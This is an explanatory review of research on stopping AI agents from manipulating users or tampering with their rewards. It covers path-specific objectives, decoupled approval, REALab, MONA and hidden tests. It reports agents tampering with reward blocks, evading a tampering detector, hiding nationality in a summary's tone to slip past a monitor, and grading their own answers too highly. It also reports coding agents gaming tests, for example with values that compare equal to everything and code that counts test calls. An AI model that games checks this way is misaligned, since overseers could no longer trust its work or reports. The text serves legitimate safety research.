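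With 20 recommenders and a round of copying every 10 steps, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, so it seems only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the opportunity. The performance measure was accuracy throughout, so the change in training was enough to reveal the incentive.

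Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the users it has changed pass to another learner. This worked well in two simpler tests but not on the news site. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to the copies becoming too different to show how a learner's current users would have developed without the recommender. Learners also eventually return to the same copy, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

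Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation again with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 2,000 steps, and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a site may try to win loyalty by giving good service. They changed the score that decides which recommenders get copied so that it used substitutes for users' actual interests. The first version used users' interests at the start. The second used the interests they would have developed with a recommender that picks articles at random. The third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step.

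All three versions slowed the drift in interests, and the one with the random recommender did marginally better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the slower drift probably doesn't come from worse recommendations. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later it improved accuracy and caused more drift.

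The paper plots these results but does not quantify the reduction. The setting is also artificial, with one-layer networks as recommenders and simulated users who are built to like anything more once they have seen it. Some drift remained under every method. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some, and accurate ones cause more because they show the same topics more often.

### Why experiments cannot supply the score

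The designers of the news site could compute the substituted interests because they had written the simulation. In the real world they would have to estimate them, and beyond a single time step even unlimited experiments would not be enough. The difficulty arises when the action affects a variable that affects the reward both by a route the designers keep and by a route they cut. The robust state at the next step is usually such a variable. The calculation has to use two values for it at once, the value under the candidate action for the route they keep and the value under the default action for the route they cut.

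Suppose a site can open with headline A, the candidate, or headline B, the default. Half the users click whichever headline they see, and users come to like the topic if and only if they click. The site earns 1 from every user who clicks and likes the topic, so each headline earns an average of 0.5 per user. Liking the topic is the delicate variable, so the path-specific score of headline A is the share of users who would click on A and would also have come to like the topic after seeing B. This score is 0.5 if the same users would click on either headline, and 0 if each headline appeals to a different half of the users. An experiment would give the same results in both cases, because no user can see both headlines first.

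Farquhar and colleagues point out that further assumptions can settle the matter, and that designers can make them in a simulated environment. Weaker assumptions, they say, may at least give bounds. They also say that all their approximations remove the control incentive even when the estimates are inaccurate. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent with a badly wrong score may do its job poorly.

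The designers also need the right diagram. In the appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues show that two diagrams can represent the same situation and both satisfy an older, weaker notion of causality, yet imply different incentives. Only the fully causal diagram gets the incentives right. To draw it, the designers must divide the world into variables, and for the news site they must also observe people's interests, which is hard outside a simulation. Someone must also decide which variables count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They classify loyalty as robust, but a critic of addictive apps might well classify it as delicate.

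### Influence without an incentive

Because an agent may still change $Z$ as a side effect, the method needs a third property, stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files protects them from accidents but not from an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit systems with this kind of protection because they remove the intent to manipulate but still allow accidental changes.

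One counterexample is enough to show that a system is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a system is stable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a fair assumption for reward code that designers can isolate, or for political preferences, which already withstand many competing pressures. The users on the simulated news site clearly don't meet this assumption.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raised a more serious objection to the recommender that Carey and colleagues had proposed, which predicts clicks from the user's original opinions. A commenter on the post gives an example in which that recommender works. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user leaves the first time they don't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post 40% of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas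 that they click on every later one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. The proposed recommender uses the user's original opinions and predicts about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats.

Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that sells weapons. A matching algorithm pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, credits the weapon and buys it. To stop this, the designers have the algorithm predict purchases from the player's *original* ranking of the weapons. This works if the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns that swords are useful in either case, and would buy the cheaper one under the original ranking.

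If a mace replaces the flashy sword, a player who loses to it ranks maces higher and also learns a little about how to use one. These two changes always occur together in the algorithm's data, so the data contain no players with the new skill and the old ranking. The algorithm still has to predict what such a player would buy. If it has learned that rankings drive purchases, it predicts a longsword and the remedy works. But it could have learned that skill drives purchases, which fits the data equally well. In that case it predicts a mace and keeps arranging defeats by mace, as it would have under the original objective.

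More varied data would help, but perhaps only partly, because the few players who learn to use the mace and keep their old ranking may be unusual, such as an artist who buys it for its looks. The algorithm would then plan for everybody as if they were like these players. Armstrong and Gorman expect trouble whenever the delicate variable shares information with variables that the designers haven't treated as delicate. Proposition 1 remains true in such cases, but it assumes a correct causal model, and here the agent learns a wrong one that its data can't refute.

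A designer could also treat the player's skill as delicate. A commenter finds that this helps, but that each additional delicate variable makes the agent worse at increasing purchases. A designer willing to accept this could more easily choose opponents at random.

Carey and colleagues accepted in the same discussion that a variable can be influenced even when there is no control incentive on it. They changed the name to *instrumental* control incentive, to separate influence as a means from influence as a side effect. Another reply in the thread called this too mild, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. That seems right about the matching algorithm, and the new name doesn't change the effect on the player who buys the mace. Farquhar and colleagues later described such cases as incentivised side effects, for instance when the posts that most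 interest a user are also the ones that would radicalise them, and left them to future work. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader impact incentive, which covers both kinds of influence, and gives a graphical test for ruling it out.

Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that a learning rule can also produce influence of this sort. Their agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The discount factor is zero, so only the current reward counts and the agent should always defect. A Q-learning agent nevertheless cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it mostly repeats its last action, it usually cooperates right after cooperating, when rewards are high, and defects right after defecting, when rewards are low. It therefore attributes the benefits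 of its previous action to its present one.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes a related case in which there are two learners. In this common design, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's only objective is a good score from the critic, so by the path rule it has no control incentive over the state of the world. But the critic learns to predict real reward, and the actor ends up behaving as if it had that incentive. The path rule misses this because it assumes that nothing besides the actor adapts.

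### Ignoring every later state

*MONA* (2025) applies the same path rule to a design that doesn't require anyone to list the delicate variables. The agent chooses each action to maximize only that step's reward, which includes a supervisor's approval of the action. The supervisor has to consider the long-term consequences. The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the next state and both parts of the current step's reward, but not over later states and rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent admits a control incentive over all of these states and rewards.

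This approach treats the whole future as something the agent shouldn't use, and it avoids the need to estimate what would have happened under a default action. But the agent can pursue a long plan only as far as the supervisor's approval guides it. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, so it may try to mislead the supervisor within a single step. The experiments with population-based training suggest that if developers train several agents this way and keep copying those with the highest total reward over whole tasks, the selection could favour agents that influence later states, even though no single update rewards them for it.

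## Feedback separated from the action taken

An agent trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the supervisor within a step, because its current action affects the rating that action gets. Designers can break this link by having the supervisor rate something other than what the agent is doing.

### When observed reward can mean anything

The idea comes from work on a more basic problem, which is whether an agent can learn anything from feedback it has no reason to trust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state $s$ of the world an intended reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward

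$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the corruption function $C_s$ returns 1 there whatever the intended reward is. The model treats broken sensors, software bugs and deliberate tampering alike, and the agent sees only the possibly corrupted reward $\hat R$.

If there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no learner does well. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. Both readings may be correct, or both may be reversed. The robot sees the same numbers in either case, so it can't adapt its behaviour to the true one. If it always showers and the readings are reversed, it loses 1 per step compared with the best policy. If it splits its time equally, it loses 0.5 per step in both cases, and no policy has a better worst case.

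The general proof works the same way. For every possible world there is a mirror world with intended reward $1-\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function that hides the difference, so an agent gets identical observations in both. Its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Regret is how much less intended reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. Everitt and colleagues show that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

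This is not very surprising, since arbitrary corruption removes every connection between observed and intended reward. A second, more worrying theorem assumes that only a few states are corrupt (two are enough for the proof), that most states have a fairly high reward, and that the agent can move freely between states. It applies both to an agent that maximises observed reward and to one that treats observed reward merely as evidence about the intended reward. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, both can lose $1-1/n$ per step in the long run, which is 0.99 for 100 states. The second agent does no better because each state gives information only about its own reward. Once the agent has visited all of them, it settles on the one whose observed reward looks best, and if that observation is false, nothing it observes later will contradict it.

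### Reports from other states

An agent can do better if it also gets feedback about states it is not in. Several methods already provide this. An agent can watch an expert, whose choice of route shows which destinations are better. It can read stories, which describe the value of events elsewhere. Or a supervisor can occasionally give a careful evaluation of a situation the agent is not in. Everitt and colleagues call all of these decoupled reinforcement learning.

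Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and an agent knows that its feedback is corrupt in at most one of them. An ordinary agent gets feedback only about the room it is in. If the feedback is 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, the true values could be (0, 1), or they could be (0, 0) or (1, 1) with one false report. A decoupled agent gets feedback about both rooms in each room. If both reports are (0, 1), those values must be correct, because both rooms would have to be corrupt for them to be wrong. If the two reports disagreed, the agent would need a third room to tell which was correct.

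More generally, suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn the intended reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be safe, such as the lab, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ reports are wrong and all the correct ones agree, so a majority vote gives the intended reward. Learning takes a finite time, but the proof uses an agent that moves at random. For 100 states, four actions and an average of ten steps between the most distant states, its bound is about $4\times10^{19}$ steps.

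The limit on $q$ matters more than the time. Without it, the impossibility result applies again, because an agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt. The assumption also requires that corruption depend on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. This fits a faulty sensor but not a supervisor who wrongly believes that bleach cleans carpets. She will give the same bad rating wherever the robot asks her, and the majority vote will confirm it.

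### Sampling an action and a query

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, let the agent choose what to ask about. At each step it takes an action $A_t$ and also sends a query $K_t$. It then observes the feedback

$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c\bigl(S_{t+1},K_t,\delta(S_t,K_t)\bigr).$$

Here $\delta(S_t,K_t)$ is the supervisor's honest answer, and $c$ is the corruption, which depends on the state of the world *after* the action. The paper's example is a personal assistant program that learns from its user's ratings. The program could get the user hooked on games, which would make her wishes easier to predict and her ratings higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning from ratings is the special case in which the query is always the action the agent takes.

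Uesato and colleagues build their method, decoupled approval, on this model. As in MONA, the supervisor's approval already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest expected approval. At each step it draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other. It carries out the first, $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$. It asks the supervisor about the second, $k$, and learns only from her answer $\tilde d$:

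$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the program drew only one action and used it for both purposes, this would be the ordinary policy-gradient update with approval as the reward.

Decoupled approval lets the supervisor give her rating after the agent has acted, even if the agent has tampered with the feedback by then. A more obvious way to protect the rating would be to have her rate each action before the agent carries it out, but then the agent would have to wait for her at every step.

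The guarantee covers tampering that adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the query was about. The observed rating is then $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$, where the offset $c_{s'}$ depends on the new state. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, so are $c_{s'}$ and $k$, and the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr].$$

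The last factor is zero, since

$$\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The offset therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as if nobody could tamper.

Suppose an agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to all feedback. An ordinary learner gets 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner that tampers half the time adds 5 to the average rating of both queries. Working then averages $1+5=6$ and tampering $0+5=5$, so the learner shifts towards working. If one parameter controls the probability $p$ of tampering, as with the robot that covered its camera, the average change in that parameter is proportional to $p(1-p)(5-6)=-0.25$. Without corruption it would be proportional to $p(1-p)(0-1)$, which is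 also $-0.25$.

The offset cancels only on average, and it makes single updates much noisier. In this example, it raises their standard deviation from 0.25 to about 3.7. It takes about 220 updates before the average signal is as large as its standard error, compared with one update without tampering. The noise falls as the agent tampers less.

The version for Q-learning needs a correction. Q-learning normally queries the actions with the highest current estimates much more often than the rest, so its estimates for the rest are out of date. If those estimates date from a time when the agent tampered more or less than it does now, the offsets no longer match. Uesato and colleagues therefore give more weight to answers about rarely queried actions. They found that without this correction, the algorithm can converge to tampering.

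### A test with movable rewards

In most simulators, nothing inside the simulated world can touch the channel that carries the reward to the agent. REALab, the 3D platform that Kumar and colleagues built, has no such protected channel. It stores each number as the distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block makes the next reading wrong, and moving the other makes all later readings wrong as well.

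Uesato and colleagues ran their main test on a task called Unlock Door. The agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can stand on a sensor to open a door to another room, which holds a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading on the blocks ever differed from the correct feedback by more than 10, and they measured performance by the actual value of the apples collected.

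| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning, coupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval Q-learning, decoupled without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Approval Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients, coupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval policy gradients, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
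| Standard, trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate at which an agent does so by accident. Decoupled policy gradients reduced tampering to that level.

Much of the improvement came before decoupling, since the coupled approval agents already tampered far less than the standard one. They collected apples as intended and threw blocks only when they came across them, because a short-sighted agent does not work to create chances to tamper. They also learned from better feedback than the standard agent, so short-sightedness may not explain the whole difference. With policy gradients, decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%. The results are averages over only two training runs, but tampering rates for these agents differed by less than 3% between runs, so this reduction looks real.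 The gain in return from 13.4 to 13.7 could easily be chance, since returns varied by up to 1.

The detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering, caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not seen, but it failed to prevent tampering when used in training. The experimenters used it to penalise a new agent and to end any episode in which it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent learned to go back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, and the simulated supervisor in these experiments did not try to recognise it.

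That supervisor was unrealistically good, however. Her ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. The approval agents also trained for about 100 million steps, with a rating at every step, and a person giving one rating per second would need more than three years to do the same. A person would also find it harder to rate actions she never sees carried out, because she would have to imagine their results. The experiment is good evidence about what the agents have an incentive to do, given accurate approval, but little evidence about whether people could supply that approval.

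### Tampering that praises itself

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about offsets too strong for many real settings. How much the assumption matters depends on the form of tampering. In the table below, the agent from the earlier example tampers with probability $p$ and learns by decoupled approval. Working still has an approval of 1 and tampering 0.

| Effect of tampering on the feedback | Average rating of working | Average rating of tampering | Training favours working |
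|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every rating | $1+10p$ | $10p$ | always |
| Replaces every rating with 10 | $1+9p$ | $10p$ | unless $p=1$ |
| Reverses the sign of every rating | $1-2p$ | $0$ | if $p<0.5$ |
| Adds 10 to ratings of tampering only | $1$ | $10p$ | if $p<0.1$ |

Replacing every rating breaks the assumption but does little harm, because the agent still learns from the ratings it leaves alone. The last row shows the serious case, in which an action raises the feedback specifically for queries about itself. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. For example, the cleaning robot might hand its supervisor a leaflet on the value of handing out leaflets. She then rates leaflets highly whenever the robot asks about them, but her opinion of mopping stays the same.

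Even then, decoupling helps as long as the action is rare. Below 10%, the robot seldom asks about leaflets while the supervisor is under the influence of one, so training makes leaflets rarer still. Above 10%, each increase makes the next one more likely. The coupled learner has no such threshold, because it gets the inflated rating for a leaflet every time it tries one. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee may still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at every step, and that this helps explain the results in REALab, where their assumption doesn't strictly hold either. They leave the proof to later work. A lasting effect would make things worse. If the supervisor remembers the leaflet for a week, almost every query that week gets an inflated rating, however rarely the robot hands one out.

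A language model that grades its own answers is an extreme case, because the grade is part of the action and applies only to that action. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The model writes an answer $y$ and then a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. If $g$ is the reward, the best policy is to write $g=1$ after every answer. Honest grading earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per step, which is at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ less than this policy earns.

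The study compares three training setups. In the first, the models don't grade themselves, and the reward comes from an outside measure of quality. In the second, they grade themselves, but the reward still comes only from the outside measure. In the third, their own grade is the reward. The second and third use identical prompts. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

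On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when its own grades determined it, while measured quality stagnated at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. Averaged over each condition, self-assigned grades on this task exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. On film reviews, the excess was only about 0.20 when grades determined the reward, and near zero or negative when they didn't. Clear right answers seem to limit inflation but don't prevent it, since Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic while still getting about 75% of the answers right.

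The 0.55 is less alarming than it looks because some of the apparent overconfidence comes from comparing two different scales. The outside measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so even a good summary that uses different words scores well below 1. The comparison between the conditions is more reliable, since both use the same scale. Learning stopped because training raises the probability of answers that earned more than the recent average, and no answer can beat that average once every answer gets a grade of 1.

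Removing the grade from the reward is a cruder fix than decoupled approval, because it requires another source of feedback. A closer analogue to decoupled approval would be to train one copy of the model's answers on another copy's grades, and never to train the grading itself on those grades. The study did not try this, but it warns that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

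### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The coupled approval agents in REALab tampered only when an opportunity lay on their way. *MONA* (the name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) builds on this short-sightedness and does without the separate query. The supervisor rates the action the agent actually takes. In state $s_i$ the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

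$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The approval has to be a forecast, and must not depend on what the action turned out to cause.

The paper tests this on three tasks in which an early action can set up a later reward hack. In the two language-model tasks, both methods get the same feedback, and the only difference is that ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the first action with the reward for the second.

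In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that should pass them. Another copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The program's reward is mostly the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes. To leave room for improvement, the experimenters told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

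After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a list-sorting problem by writing ten copies of the same test, which checked that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 comes out unchanged. Its program returned whatever list it received. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA received less training reward but solved more problems according to separate, high-quality tests. The contrast is somewhat artificial because the reward penalized long programs, which gave the ordinary agent another reason to leave out the sorting.

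In the second task, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The experimenters constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality (Welsh applicants should get the loan and English ones should not), but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

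MONA came close to that limit, and the ordinary agent exceeded it while hardly ever triggering the monitor. The ordinary agent described the same facts more negatively if the applicant was English, then used the tone to make its decision. When the experimenters swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and MONA's did not. The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed its sign, so that it *rewarded* mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. The paper suggests that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding the final decision can produce a hidden code, but it gives little evidence that the monitor caused the agent to hide the information.

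In the third task, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. Even if this takes all 50 steps of an episode, the agent gets $2-0.5=1.5$, more than it can get without blocking the camera. The approval came from a policy that pushes in a single box, with random noise added to imitate a fallible supervisor.

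The experimenters varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common. Noisier approval made the short-sighted agent worse at the task, so it needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, though, the agent mostly did the job without cheating at some horizon. In another test, they started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

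These are small demonstrations. The language-model tasks have two steps each, and the paper presents their main results as curves, with few numbers. The code for the grid is public, but the language models were trained using proprietary details, so outsiders can't repeat that part exactly. The paper also describes an auction task in which two agents could have colluded on low bids. The ordinary agents explored collusion but did not settle on it, so the task could not show whether MONA prevents it.

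### Hacks within a step, and the price of approval

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model can already hack the reward in the second step by writing a program that recognises the inputs of the ten tests and returns the expected outputs. In conversation, a model can flatter the user in a single reply. Decoupling the query from the action taken would help only if the hack did not specifically raise the ratings of queries about itself, but flattery usually does raise them.

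The designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the supervisor to judge. A robot that moves one joint at a time needs many steps for almost any hack, but a coding agent whose single action is "finish the project" may carry out an entire hack in one step. Uesato and colleagues had already made this point about approval agents with high-level actions, as a reason to add decoupling. The two methods can be combined, but the supervisor would then have to rate large actions that nobody has carried out.

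Short-sighted training doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. If the first step of a hack happens to earn approval for some other reason, the agent can end up in a position where it needs only one more step to complete the hack. *MONA* acknowledges this but argues that finding a hack by chance is much less dangerous than searching for one.

The main drawback is weaker performance, because the supervisor may not recognise a good plan. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that at first looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A supervisor would probably have rated it poorly, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it. The agent can still surpass its supervisor to some extent. The paper proves that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, perfect MONA training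 produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. It did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could mostly detect and correct one by one.

Designers who base approval on results to recover some performance can bring the hack back. In a variant of the loan task, the experimenters gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. Because the frozen copy never changed, the agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions. It still learned which tone made the frozen copy accept or reject, and nationality again determined the outcome.

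Approval can depend on results to different degrees. A supervisor who asks whether an action would help *her* finish the task gives the safest but most restrictive ratings. She allows more if she predicts how useful the action would be to the agent. She could also get a forecast from people who know more than she does, but in the loan task good forecasters might notice the hidden tone and correctly predict a high reward without telling her why. At the other extreme, she lets the agent finish the task in the real world and rates each action by the final reward, which makes MONA ordinary reinforcement learning.

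## Hidden tests for coding agents

Developers usually base a coding agent's reward on tests of the finished code rather than having a supervisor approve each step, so the agent can gain reward by fitting its code to the tests without doing the job. The simplest protection is to keep the tests where the agent can't read them. This is probably the closest current practice to the adversarial blinding proposed in 2016, though it withholds the information instead of erasing it from the network.

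### Hidden contents and a hidden grader

*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, describes such a grader. The agent receives a written description of a problem and a repository (the files that make up a program) as it was before the fix. It can edit files, run any command and use the internet. Once it finishes, the grader discards its changes to any file that belongs to the hidden tests, puts the hidden versions in place and runs them. The tests include some that failed before the fix and should now pass, and others that already passed and should still do so.

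Hidden tests protect the reward in two ways. The grader overwrites the test files, so an agent gains nothing by weakening a hidden test, even if it knows which file to edit. *FrogNano* classes such an edit as reward hacking that is present but not effective. The agent also can't see the expected outputs, so it can't copy them into its code. This secrecy is the more fragile protection. *FrogNano* also counts it as reward hacking when an agent obtains the hidden tests or the reference solution through a channel that should have stayed closed. Agents have done this on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects, by looking at future commits, the later versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

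Designers can hide what a grader checks or hide that it exists. An agent that expects hidden tests but doesn't know what they check has a reason to solve the general problem. An agent that doesn't expect them may fit its code to the visible tests, so hiding the tests' existence helps more with detecting cheating than with preventing it. Their existence is also hard to keep hidden from language models. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists reasoning about hidden tests among the behaviours of coding agents deciding on their final changes.

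### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit tests they can see. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and changes the tests to contradict the written task. In the one-off version, for example, a test that correctly required $f(2)=4$ is changed to require 5. In the conflicting version, the suite requires both 4 and 5. An agent can therefore pass only by violating the specification. The prompts instruct agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they find a flawed one.

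A language model wrote the altered tests. Zhong and colleagues discarded any SWE-bench tests that the known correct fix or an unchanged repository could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. They did not check the tests for the 103 LiveCodeBench problems this way, because those problems lack standard solutions.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer Anthropic models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of all impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. None passed a conflicting task, so their rates on the one-off version alone are twice as high.

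| Model | Impossible tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 50% |
| o3 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 49% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 3.3% |

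The last four rows don't show a trend, because GPT-5 had no tools in that test and the newer models did. *Truthgate* has a single author at a small lab, but it suggests that models still fit code to visible tests.

The 2025 models cheated in several ways. GPT-5 created a value that compares as equal to any string, so two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how many times a test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. In *Truthgate*, every cheat was code that handled the altered test as a special case.

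These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and call for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Opus 4.1. Some of the cheats are also fairly innocent, such as correcting a wrong test, which breaks the agent's instructions but which a programmer might welcome.

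Zhong and colleagues also varied access to the SWE-bench tests. By default, agents could read and edit the tests. In a read-only condition, the grader reverted any changes agents made to them. In a third condition, the tests were hidden. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests, which was Opus 4.1's main method. Agents could still cheat by writing special cases for the tests or returning values that compare as equal to everything.

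The near-zero rate partly follows from the design. An agent that can't see that a test wrongly expects 5 has hardly any way of producing a 5. Most of the few attempts that still passed seem to have been solutions general enough to accommodate unexpected tests. The result shows that these cheats depend on reading the tests, but not that the agents became less willing to cheat.

The loss of honest performance is probably due to details in the tests that the written task leaves out. If the task description only mentions an error message but the hidden test requires specific wording, a competent agent can fail. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only. A developer can also combine the two by showing the agent some tests and hiding the rest.

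### Held-out tests as a detector

If code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the agent may have fitted it to the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) checked how well this pattern indicates cheating. For each of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, they held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten. The agents could read and edit the remaining cases and didn't know that any were missing. Three commercial agents attempted every problem: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

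On 145 problems with a clear specification, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers found that only two were reward hacks. Three were heuristics, which work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The other nine problems had faulty tests or tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. The detector flagged five solutions to these problems, and all five were reward hacks.

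The detector also missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the test suite covered the possible inputs poorly. Hidden cases drawn at random from a suite have the same gaps as the visible ones. If a shortcut gives the right answer on 95% of such cases, it will pass all ten hidden cases in a set of ten about 60% of the time.

Some of Claude's hard-coded solutions even failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results would not detect them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) excludes such solutions from its hacking rate because code that fails the visible tests has neither solved the task nor exploited the reward. That makes sense for judging what training will reinforce, but a study of how willing agents are to cheat should also count the failed attempts.

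Language models that read the submitted code did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and, as far as Gabor and colleagues know, missed no hacks. Hidden tests added very little. But the reviewers mainly looked at solutions that some detector had already flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would not be counted.

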